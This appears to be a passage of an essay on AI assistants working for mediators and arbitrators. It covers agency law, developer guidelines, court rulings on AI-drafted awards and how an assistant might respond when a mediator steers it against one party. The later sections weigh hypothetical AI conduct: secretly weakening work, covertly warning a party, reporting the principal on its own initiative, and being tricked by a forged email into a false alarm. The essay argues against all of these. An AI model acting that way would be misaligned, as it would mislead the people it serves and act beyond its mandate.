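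Recent work on AI and the law of agency mostly starts from a simpler relationship, in which a person wants something and the AI gets it for them. Kolt uses the standard American definition of agency, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Applied directly, this definition would make the assistant the mediator's agent, working for her benefit. Riedl and Desai illustrate the duty of loyalty with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not keep the difference.

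In mediation, the person most tempted to profit at the parties' expense may be the mediator. If she presses Farm B in order to please Farm A's lawyers, she is using the farms' dispute to win future work for herself. An assistant loyal only to her would be helping with the kind of self-dealing that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. Agency law can still be useful, but the analysis has to include the mediator's relationship with the parties as well as the assistant's relationship with the mediator.

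The developer's loyalties matter too. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The buyer may never learn about the cheaper offer. Similarly, a developer with ties to Farm A could bias a mediator's assistant in the farm's favour. Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers of assistants for extended use owe their users fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach them even if no user is harmed. The auditors' rules on independence work similarly.

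Lange's account is about what developers owe their users, and Farm B may never use the assistant. According to Lange, a fiduciary relationship arises when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. The mediator has undertaken only to treat Farm B impartially, not to advance its interests. If she tells both farms that an impartial assistant will help with the paperwork, they may reasonably rely on that, and it seems fair to hold her and perhaps the developer to it. This goes further than Lange, who is concerned with individual users and leaves for later work the conflicts between users whose interests can't all be served.

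Tests of loyalty have also begun with the simpler relationship. *Loyal Agent Evals*, a legal framework for evaluating AI agents, includes 40 scenarios about loyalty to consumers and 7 about loyalty to businesses. A high score on scenarios like these would be a good sign in a shopping agent, but it would not show that the agent could work for a mediator, who has no side for it to be loyal to.

### What the developers' documents imply

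Askell and colleagues, who develop Claude, use the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, operators (who build products with Claude) and users (who talk to it). Principals are distinct from people whose *interests* Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in the conversation. If a mediation service provides the software, the service is the operator and the mediator is a user. The farms are not principals unless they use the software themselves.

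When Claude negotiates for someone, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate toward the other party, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". This guidance is written for cases where Claude acts for one side. In a mediation, each side is an "other party", so on a literal reading Claude should be honest and considerate toward both sides and represent neither. That is close to what one would want from a mediator's assistant, but it does not fit the idea that the assistant is loyal to both parties.

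It does leave a gap, because Claude would still be acting on behalf of the mediator and might help her press one of the people it doesn't represent. The honesty rules would not prevent the letter to Farm B, since everything in it is accurate. Even an exaggerated letter might be allowed, because Askell and colleagues apply those rules only to Claude's own sincere assertions, and say that Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. Whether Claude should help a user mislead somebody else depends on its rules about avoiding harm.

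Claude's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. A mediator's duty of impartiality is much like a safety code, because it protects people other than the one giving the instructions. "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" is also one of more than a dozen values that Claude should weigh, along with the severity of the harm. A few units of water might not weigh much against the mediator's wishes, so it is hard to predict from the text whether Claude would write the letter.

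A phrase about users' autonomy may be more helpful. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview", and how much water Farm B should give up is not within the mediator's purview. This implies something close to the argument from delegated authority, but doesn't state it. Their example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, and the code belongs to the programmer, whereas Farm B's water does not belong to the mediator.

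The mediation service could make things much clearer by writing the mandate into its instructions to Claude. For example, it might require Claude to offer a matching draft for the other party whenever it drafts a letter pressing one of them. When an operator and a user disagree, Claude should generally follow the operator unless that would mean seriously harming someone or working against the user, so a mediator could not cancel the rule just by typing a new request. This protection doesn't apply when a mediator sets the assistant up for herself, because she is then both operator and user.

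If the farms talk to the assistant directly, as they would in the intake interviews that some of Cole's mediators imagine, they become users. Askell and colleagues don't allow operators to turn Claude against its users' basic interests, for example by having it manipulate them with false urgency. Farm B would therefore have firmer protection against pressure in a chat window than against the same pressure in a letter that Claude drafted for the mediator to sign. The problem is worse if B does the intake interview itself while A sends everything through a lawyer, because Claude would then be acting on behalf of B but not A. A service that offers such interviews should tell both Claude and the farms that talking to the assistant doesn't make a party its client.

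OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A mediation service that builds on OpenAI's models could therefore set rules for its mediators in much the same way as one that builds on Claude.

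OpenAI's value of care is more relevant to Farm B. Newsroom America reports that this value includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. The mediators' codes are professional norms, so a model could reasonably take them into account when it drafts the letter. This seems to go further than the opening goals of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which include preventing serious harm to users or others. A one-sided letter about a few units of water would rarely count as serious harm.

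However, the new guidance on social norms is a default, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. If the guidance on professional norms works the same way, a mediator could switch off the rule meant to restrain her. That would be reasonable for a norm that protects the user, such as a habit of adding warnings. But impartiality protects the farms, so setting it aside should require the agreement of both farms or of whoever wrote the rules.

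Neither company wants its model to act as a guardian. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may instead point out consequences that the user has overlooked, as it might for someone about to send an angry email. A mediator who would be embarrassed if Farm B learned that A got no letter could benefit from such a reminder. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to keep a strong presumption in favor of conventional behavior, because it often lacks context and can repeat the same mistake across many conversations. If it has to depart from what a user wants, it should prefer raising concerns or declining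 to anything more drastic. An assistant that secretly warned Farm B about the mediator would go against both documents.

Mowshowitz also mentions a new note in the Spec that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. Under the argument for loyalty to the role, much the same rule applies to people. A mediator who may not favor Farm A herself should not be able to do it by having an assistant write the letter.

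## How much of the judgement the assistant may do

A principal can treat both parties fairly and still hand over too much of the work. Suppose the two farms had gone to arbitration instead, and the arbitrator gave an assistant all the papers, asked it for an award, skimmed the result and signed it. Even if the award were fair, the farms would have a complaint, because neither agreed to be bound by the assistant's judgement.

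### Why it matters who decides

Part of the complaint is about impartiality. Before accepting the arbitrator, the farms could read what she disclosed about her ties to each of them, and object. These checks protect the farms only if her own judgement decides the case, because the checks did not cover the assistant.

The farms also lose their chance to persuade the person who decides. Lawyers have a maxim against this, "he who decides must hear". At the hearing, Farm B's owner might explain why the August gauge readings are unreliable and convince the arbitrator. That won't help B if an assistant then writes the award from the papers alone.

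The arbitrator has the authority to decide, but she normally may not pass it on. This rule can't require her to do everything herself, since judges and arbitrators have always had help from clerks and researchers. Her case differs from those covered by the argument from delegated authority, which was about instructions that go beyond the principal's mandate.

### An award with invented authorities

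*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. Osman, which provides residential care for adults, sought about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority, which refused in 2021. The parties' agreement allowed 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, didn't send one until August 2024. An arbitrator from an agreed list of ten heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late on August 8.

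The arbitrator's award cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that did not exist. The closest real decision to the nonexistent award was about a deadline in Quebec's Labour Code, not one that parties had set by contract. The arbitrator had no other authorities for his own legal reasoning, since the remaining cases appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments.

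The health authority objected that using AI is not one of the grounds for annulment in Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure. Justice Martin Sheehan agreed, but a Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and he held that the parties were entitled to expect the arbitrator they had chosen to make the decision. He also relied on the value of writing reasons, since judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Finally, he cited an earlier ruling that an award must reflect the arbitrators' opinions alone, even if an outsider who influences it has no interest in the result. An impartial AI would therefore not have solved the problem. On April 22, 2026, he annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

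The arbitrator may well have been right to dismiss Osman's claim. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, and pointed out that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. Osman got a new arbitration because of how the arbitrator had reached his decision.

The evidence that the arbitrator had delegated the decision is weaker than the evidence that he was careless. Sheehan inferred the delegation from the invented citations, but an arbitrator who made up his own mind and then asked an AI for supporting citations could end up with the same footnotes. Sheehan also held that a party could reasonably believe the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had looked the cases up. That point is harder to answer, because it is true however the citations got into the award.

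The ruling does not prohibit AI. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and said that an award might survive if the AI had played a minimal part or the error concerned a less important issue. The law firm Gowling WLG understands him to mean that help becomes unacceptable when someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing. But courts will find it hard to tell when that has happened. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of detecting excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. An arbitrator who copied an AI's award word for word but checked every citation would leave no such signs.

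John LaPaglia's dispute with Valve, the company behind the PC games store Steam, shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator delegated a decision to AI. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in Valve's favor. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, published extracts from both sides' arguments. LaPaglia pointed to unsourced statements in the award that nobody had put in evidence, including one about horror content on the children's platform Roblox. His lawyer's clerk had also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI. ChatGPT's answer is poor evidence because chatbots are unreliable at recognizing AI-written text. Valve replied that LaPaglia had no other evidence, and that his counsel in the arbitration had recently been in trouble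 for submitting citations fabricated by AI.

The court never decided the question. On December 9, 2025, it dismissed the case because the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 needed to hear it in federal court. There seems to have been no later ruling, since Law360's list of its coverage, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, ends with the dismissal.

LaPaglia might have lost anyway. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explains that American courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. The Quebec decision may have more influence elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the ground Sheehan used closely resembles grounds in the New York Convention, the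 main treaty on enforcing awards across borders, and in the United Nations model law that many countries have adopted.

### Secretaries and the "fourth arbitrator"

Courts have dealt with a similar problem with human assistants. Arbitrators in large cases often appoint a secretary, usually a more junior lawyer, who organizes the documents and sometimes drafts parts of the award. The general rule is that secretaries may help but not decide. People outside the tribunal can rarely see whether it followed that rule.

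The best-known complaint came from Russia, which three arbitrators in The Hague ordered in 2014 to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The tribunal's assistant had recorded about 3,000 hours on the case, more than any of the arbitrators. Russia hired a linguist, who compared writing styles and concluded that the assistant had written most of the key parts of the award. Russia argued that the assistant had in effect been a "fourth arbitrator" whom nobody had appointed. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020, as did the Dutch Supreme Court in 2021. Both courts were willing to let an assistant draft as long as the arbitrators made the decisions and took responsibility for the text.

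The English High Court considered in *P v Q* (2017) whether an arbitrator may ask a secretary for views on a case. The chair of a tribunal had meant to email his secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but mistakenly sent the message to someone on that party's side. That party then tried to have the arbitrators removed. The judge refused, because an arbitrator can ask for someone's view and still reach an independent decision. But the judge thought it was safest not to ask secretaries for their views on the merits.

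The Dutch and Quebec courts took similar positions. The Yukos arbitrators worked on their case for years and took responsibility for the text, whoever had drafted it, while the Quebec arbitrator evidently had not checked his only authorities. However, Sheehan also wrote that the chosen arbitrator should not delegate drafting the decision to third parties, which is stricter than the Dutch approach.

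The parties usually learn the name of an arbitrator's secretary and can object to a conflict of interest, but they may never find out which AI model an arbitrator used. One model could also draft thousands of awards and make the same mistake in all of them, whereas a secretary works on only a handful of cases. On the other hand, an AI system can keep a complete record of what the arbitrator asked and what it answered, so a court wouldn't need a linguist to work out who wrote the award.

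### Shaping a decision without making it

An assistant can greatly influence a decision it does not make. Suppose the arbitrator in the farms' case asks for a ten-page summary of 2,000 pages of evidence. She can check each statement in the summary against the documents, but she can't easily notice what is missing. If the assistant leaves out an email in which Farm A admitted to taking extra water, she may get the case wrong even though she decides it entirely by herself. The order of the summary matters too. Cobb and Rifkin found that the party who speaks first in a mediation tends to set the terms of the discussion, and a summary that always begins with the claimant's story could have a similar effect.

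A number can influence people even when they think it is wrong. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 American federal magistrate judges how much they would award to someone with serious injuries. Some of the judges first had to rule on a claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the same threshold that ended LaPaglia's case. Nearly all of them rejected it, since the injuries were obviously worth much more. Yet the judges who ruled on the claim awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from those who had not seen it.

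A mediator who asks an assistant for a figure "just as a check" may therefore be influenced by it more than she realizes. If the assistant says Farm A should get 46 units, she may decide this is too low and propose 49, when she would otherwise have proposed 52. The assistant could reduce this risk by giving several figures and the rule behind each, such as 50 for an equal split and 52.5 for the midpoint of the zone of agreement. She would then have to weigh the reasons for each figure when choosing between them.

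Complete drafts carry a greater risk, because the reader has to find something wrong before changing anything. Radiologists are in a similar position when software suggests a reading of a scan. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced also fell, from about 82% to 46%.

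Arbitrators have weeks to think about a case and can compare the draft with the parties' arguments, so the effect on them could be much smaller. Current models are also far more capable than earlier ones. If an assistant judges simple contract disputes more accurately than most arbitrators, an arbitrator who defers to it may make fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to let parties choose an AI decision-maker, but it doesn't justify giving them one without asking.

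Accuracy also isn't the same as impartiality. Suppose that in 100 construction disputes, an assistant's drafts wrongly favor the contractor in ten cases and the owner in four. An arbitrator who catches half of each kind leaves five and two, so contractors still benefit from mistakes two and a half times as often as owners. Reviewing the drafts removes their bias only if the arbitrator catches most of the errors or is especially good at spotting those that favor contractors.

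It may help if the principal thinks first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that slowed people down, such as by having them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation, though people liked them less. Similarly, when an arbitrator asks for a draft award, her assistant could ask for her finding on each disputed issue and write the draft from her answers. If she hasn't reached any findings, it could set out the best argument for each side and the evidence it depends on, and leave the conclusion to her. Either way, she would do the judging herself, though it would take longer than getting a finished draft.

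### Baseball and the AI Arbitrator

Under a system Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, the umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike first. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge the call, and a camera system called ABS (Automated Ball-Strike) settles it. Each team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice in a game. The umpire makes the original call without seeing the machine's call, so it cannot anchor him.

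*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the machine overturned 54% of challenged calls in the first regular season. Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so this doesn't mean that umpires get half of all their calls wrong. *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (Blum, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 59%, or 71 of 121 challenges, in the first 25 playoff games. Batters won 29 of their 51 challenges, or 57%, up from 49% in the regular season. That leaves 42 wins in 70 challenges, or 60%, for pitchers and catchers.

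Teams had equal rights to challenge but did not benefit equally. By one calculation that Blum cites, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season while Cleveland lost 13.4, a gap of about a fifth of a run per game. The system still seems impartial between the teams in Gert's sense, because it measures a pitch in the same way whoever threw it. The teams differed in how well they chose which calls to challenge. That is just another skill in a sport, but it would be more troubling in an arbitration, because the party with the better lawyer would usually be the one that knew what to challenge.

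The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works in the opposite order. Its web page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes what happens after the parties have checked the AI's summaries of their submissions. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which a human arbitrator reviews and edits. It then writes an analysis of those issues, and the arbitrator can comment on it. After that, the AI drafts an award for the arbitrator to revise and issue. The arbitrator can therefore correct the reasoning before the draft exists, which is better than a single check at the end, but is still responding to the AI's analysis at every stage.

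The parties never see that analysis or the draft. They can catch a wrong date in a summary, but if the AI misreads a contract clause in its analysis, only the arbitrator can catch it before the award is final. Parties don't see a human arbitrator's drafts either, but those drafts contain the arbitrator's own thinking. Here the parties can't know how much the arbitrator added.

The association has extended the tool from construction to other commercial disputes, although it still handles only two-party cases argued on documents. Its page now attributes the claimed savings of time and money to "early results", but American Arbitration Association (2025), a leaflet from the month before the launch, already gave the same figures. Bloomberg Government reports another estimate by the association, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50% rather than 20–25%. The estimates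 may rest on different comparisons. The page omits the most useful figures for judging impartiality, which are how often human arbitrators change the AI's conclusion and whether the changes favor claimants or respondents.

Baseball's order, in which the umpire judges first and the machine checks afterwards, would not suit every dispute. The machine can check the umpire's call because the strike zone has an exact definition, but no instrument can measure "reasonable delay" in a building contract. An arbitrator could still judge first by writing a provisional decision, then ask an assistant to find the strongest objection each party would make to it.

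The AI Arbitrator has an important advantage over what happened in Quebec, because both parties agree to use it. Arbitration Matters, a blog about Canadian arbitration cases, suggests that parties may choose to entrust some or all of the decision to an AI, and would then have little room to challenge the award on that ground. This fits Sheehan's reasoning, which depended on what the parties had agreed. But if the parties agreed to have an AI draft the award for a human arbitrator, and the arbitrator signed the draft after barely reading it, they would not have received the process they chose.

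### Current rules and disclosure

California has gone further than Quebec. Senate Bill 574, which became law on September 30, 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), it also prohibits them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they tell the parties beforehand. The reach of the first prohibition depends on what counts as a "part" of decision-making. A timeline probably isn't one, but an analysis of the key issues looks very much like one. A Daily Journal article on the draft bill argued that it would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. The association insists that only the human decides, so it could argue that the tool complies. Horton, speaking to Bloomberg Government before the bill passed, thought that a categorical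 ban on AI might conflict with federal arbitration law, which generally requires courts to respect the parties' agreement.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools as well as the people who use them. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. In the latter case, the Act's preamble limits the category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. That clearly covers arbitration, but mediation is less certain because a mediator imposes no outcome. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from documents, are not in the category. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, keep records and design the systems for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of their tendency to over-rely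 on the output. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

Professional guidance mostly relies on the arbitrator's own restraint. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, advises arbitrators not to give AI their decision-making powers. In a passage quoted by Arbitration Matters, it also tells them to avoid delegating legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Read literally, this would rule out almost any useful help, since an arbitrator has little reason to request research that could not influence anything. Oliver Armas, an arbitration lawyer quoted in Saluja and Chatterjee's *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*, is much more permissive and thinks tribunals may use AI for everything "except literally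 the decision-making". That would seem to allow an AI to write a complete draft award, as long as a human approved it. The experiments on anchoring and over-reliance suggest that this is too loose. A more workable rule would let the assistant do work that the arbitrator can check against the record, and leave the arbitrator to weigh the evidence and reach the first conclusion on each issue.

Disclosure lets the parties object while an objection can still make a difference. Bloomberg Government reports that the American Arbitration Association's guidance requires arbitrators to disclose their use of AI tools to the parties, verify the output and exercise independent judgement. Armas says that his tribunals now put AI provisions in their procedural orders, the documents that set the ground rules for a case. Others on the same panel disagreed about how strict the duty to disclose should be.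 Michele Sonen of the legal research company Jus Mundi wanted tribunals to disclose their use of AI but was wary of institutions making this mandatory. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without telling the parties.

Fenner's view seems right for any use that could affect the result, though an arbitrator hardly needs to mention a spelling checker. The parties would learn very little from a general statement that the arbitrator "may use AI". They need to know whether the tool will summarize evidence, analyze issues or draft reasons. They also need to know which tool it is, so that they can check whether its developer has ties to either side.

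Mediators have less to disclose about decisions, because the parties make those themselves. The family mediation standards already advise them to get informed consent before using language models. Mediators should take particular care with their own proposals, because the parties may give a figure more weight if they think it comes from someone with years of experience of similar cases. If an assistant produced the figure of 52.5 units and the mediator only passed it on, she should tell the farms that before they respond.

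## What to do when the principal or a party tries to tilt the work

*Steering* is an attempt by the principal or a party to make the assistant's work favor one side. A mediator can do this even if she makes every decision herself, and the farms can try it through the papers they send in. Steering can be hard to recognize because mediators often ask for one-sided documents for good reasons.

### Four requests that look alike

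The draft agreement still gives Farm A 57 units of water and Farm B 43, and B has not signed. The mediator might send the assistant any of these instructions.

The mediator tells the assistant, "Take the dry-year example out of B's copy. A's lawyers send me most of my cases and I want this signed today." This is deliberate steering, because she knows the example would show B's share falling to 38.7 units and is hiding it to please A's lawyers.

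A mediator tells the assistant, "B is being stubborn again. Give me three ways to bring it round." She is honest but biased. A's lawyer writes short, polite emails and B's owner writes long, angry ones, and she has gradually come to see B as the problem. She hasn't considered that B may have worked out the dry-year figure for itself.

A mediator might tell the assistant, "A is paying 80% of my fee, and its lawyer wants A's wording used throughout. Please redo the draft." The Model Standards allow unequal fees only if they don't affect how the mediator behaves. She may not even like A's wording, and may just want to avoid an argument with the party paying most of her fee.

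A mediator might tell the assistant, "B is sure a court would give it 60 units. Write ten hard questions I can ask B in private." The request is proper as long as the mediator would do the same to A if A were expecting 80. It may look like the most one-sided request of all, because every question will count against B, but mediators routinely test parties' expectations this way and call it *reality testing*. A court that divided the water by land would give B about 33 units, and B ought to consider that before turning down 43.

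People seldom state their motives when they give instructions. Without its second sentence, the first request could come from a mediator who plans to go through the example with B in person. The assistant can instead consider whether the work gives a party more or less of what it needs to make its decision. The hard questions give B more, and removing the example gives it less. The assistant can also consider whether the mediator would be content for the other farm to get the same treatment. Neither test depends on her motive, which is useful because a mediator who is unaware of her bias would sincerely deny it.

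### From a question to a refusal

The mildest response is to do the work, and that is the right response to the reality-testing request. The assistant should write the questions well and not open with a paragraph about fairness, because a mediator who got a lecture before every private session would soon switch to another assistant. Askell and colleagues list habits they don't want in Claude, including assuming bad intent without need, adding unnecessary warnings and moralizing at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

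The assistant should ask for a reason only if some answer would change what it does. For example, "Is there a reason B shouldn't have the dry-year example?" has several innocent answers. A dishonest mediator can make one up, and the assistant can't check it, but she would have to put a false statement in writing, and some people won't do that.

Often the assistant can point out the asymmetry in its own work without questioning the mediator's reasons. It might say that it has now written three notes on the weaknesses in B's case and none on A's. This is probably the best response to a mediator who is honest but biased, because she would resent an accusation but might be surprised by the count. The count could mislead, since she may have spent an hour on the phone challenging A's case. The assistant should present it as a fact about what it has written and let her explain it.

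The assistant can go a little further by offering to do the same work for the other side. Writing ten hard questions for A would take it less than a minute, so the mediator can't say that she has no time. But the same work can affect the two farms differently. Removing the dry-year example from both copies would hurt only B, because A's lawyer already understands the clause. The work has to match in its effect on each farm, so A's ten questions needn't be as harsh as B's if A's hopes are more realistic.

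The assistant should decline when the breach is plain, as when the mediator says she is hiding the example to please A's lawyers. The request about A's wording is less clearly a breach. If A's lawyer just prefers "allocation" to "share", the change is harmless. If the lawyer wants the draft to refer to "B's excessive use", the assistant should refuse that phrase and offer one that both farms could accept.

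When Claude declines a request, Askell and colleagues want it to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, and it must not hand over deliberately weak work while implying it is its best. Secretly weak work would be especially bad in a mediation, because an assistant that quietly softened a letter to B would be steering the mediation in B's favor, and the mediator would sign the letter without knowing.

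They also want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway. If the assistant sent A its revised terms and only then refused to prepare B's, A would have extra time to study its own.

Declining to delete the example gives B only limited protection, because the mediator can delete it herself in a few seconds and B won't know.

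### Whether to tell anyone else

That is the best reason for an assistant to go further and tell somebody. The farms seem the obvious ones to tell, because they stand to lose. B can walk out of the mediation at any time, so it could act on a warning immediately. The assistant may also be the only witness.

The assistant could instead tell the institution that appointed the mediator, such as a mediation service. That would help B more slowly but do less damage if the assistant were wrong. The institution can hear the mediator's side, look at her other cases and, if necessary, replace her without ending the talks. American lawyers generally have to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, so it isn't obvious that an assistant should keep quiet.

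However, an assistant has good reasons not to report people on its own initiative. Askell and colleagues discuss a much more serious case, in which Claude finds evidence during a task that the operator is running a huge financial fraud that will harm thousands of people. Even there, they want Claude to start from a strong presumption against acting alone. Most of their reasons also apply to mediation.

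Claude often has limited context. It may not know of an innocent explanation, or that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. For example, the mediator might have already explained the dry-year figure to B over the phone. Unlike a worried employee, Claude also can't always check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague.

Someone may also be deceiving Claude to provoke it into raising a false alarm. If Farm A wanted to get out of the mediation without taking the blame, it could forge an email that made the mediator look corrupt, include it in its papers, and let Claude report the mediator. The more readily assistants report people, the more likely such a plan is to work.

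Claude can also repeat a mistake across many conversations. Suppose one assistant worked on all of the 21,000 or so civil and commercial mediations in England and Wales each year, and the mediator deliberately favored a party in one case out of 200. If the assistant caught 80% of those mediators and wrongly accused 1% of the others, it would report 84 guilty mediators and 209 innocent ones. Apart from the number of cases, these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the rate of false accusations. If that rate were 0.1%, the assistant would report about 21 innocent mediators.

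The argument from scale is therefore much weaker for a very accurate assistant. Askell and colleagues accept something like this, since they expect to give Claude more freedom to act on its own judgement as tools for verifying and sharing information improve. But even a rare mistake can do serious harm here. If the assistant wrongly tells B that the mediator is corrupt, B will probably leave, and an apology is unlikely to bring it back.

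For now, the assistant should not contact the farms on its own initiative to accuse the mediator. Askell and colleagues allow for independent action when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high. A few units of irrigation water would not meet that standard, though a bribe in a dispute over a city's drinking water might.

Telling the institution is easier to defend if the institution has arranged for it in advance. A mediation service that provides the assistant could instruct it to refer plain breaches to a named person, and tell its mediators and the parties about this before they start. The assistant would then be following a rule that everyone knew about, and a person would decide what to do next. A mediator who works alone and sets up her own assistant has no such service, so in most cases the assistant would have to stop at declining to help. Even when reporting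 is properly arranged, it may lead mediators to stop using the assistant for delicate work, and the assistant then couldn't point out asymmetries in that work.

Even if the assistant doesn't report the mediator, it must not lie for her. If B asks it whether the two copies of the draft are the same, it must not say yes. It could decline to answer and suggest that B ask the mediator.

With the parties' consent, a service could also have someone inspect the assistant's records in a random sample of cases, so that the service doesn't have to rely on the assistant to work out who is guilty. A large experiment in India suggests that random checks can be very effective, at least when combined with other changes.

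### How incentives bend human neutrals

In the state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories have to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the study to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

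Plants in the new system could not choose their auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report concluded. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

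The old system was largely corrupt. The colleges also measured emissions at some of those plants, without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

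Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and the same auditors reported higher, more accurate pollution levels in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest people. Under the old system, an auditor who filed a false report could lose their certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

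Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who needed the plant's business next year would have a reason to be lenient even if somebody did check. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover the cost of taking all the samples, and the new fee was nearly twice that. Some of the false readings may have come from auditors who never took a measurement.

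A neutral person can favor one side without being paid by either. Football referees have some discretion over how much time to add at the end of a match for stoppages, and a longer match gives the losing team another chance to score. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism under social pressure*, found that referees favored the home team when adding time, and attributed this to a wish to satisfy the crowd.

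Békés, Borza and Fleck (2024) returned to the question in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, using data on 18,118 matches in the five leading European leagues. When one team was a single goal ahead after 90 minutes, referees added an average of 13 seconds more if the home team was losing than if it was winning, which confirmed the bias. Added time in these matches averaged a little over four minutes. The bias was just as large in matches played in empty stadiums during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the crowd doesn't seem to be the cause.

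Békés and colleagues think the pressure comes from the home club. Its staff look after the referee, often for the whole day, and its star players and manager argue with decisions they don't like. Referees gave the most successful third of clubs more than twice as much help as the others. The researchers found no sign that referees who favored top clubs were rewarded with more prestigious matches. Their explanation is less certain than the result about crowds, because they inferred the pressure from how successful each club was, and a referee might defer to a famous club wherever the match took place. Still, the study suggests that a neutral person can become partial without being paid or promised anything.

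### Who should pay for the assistant and set it up

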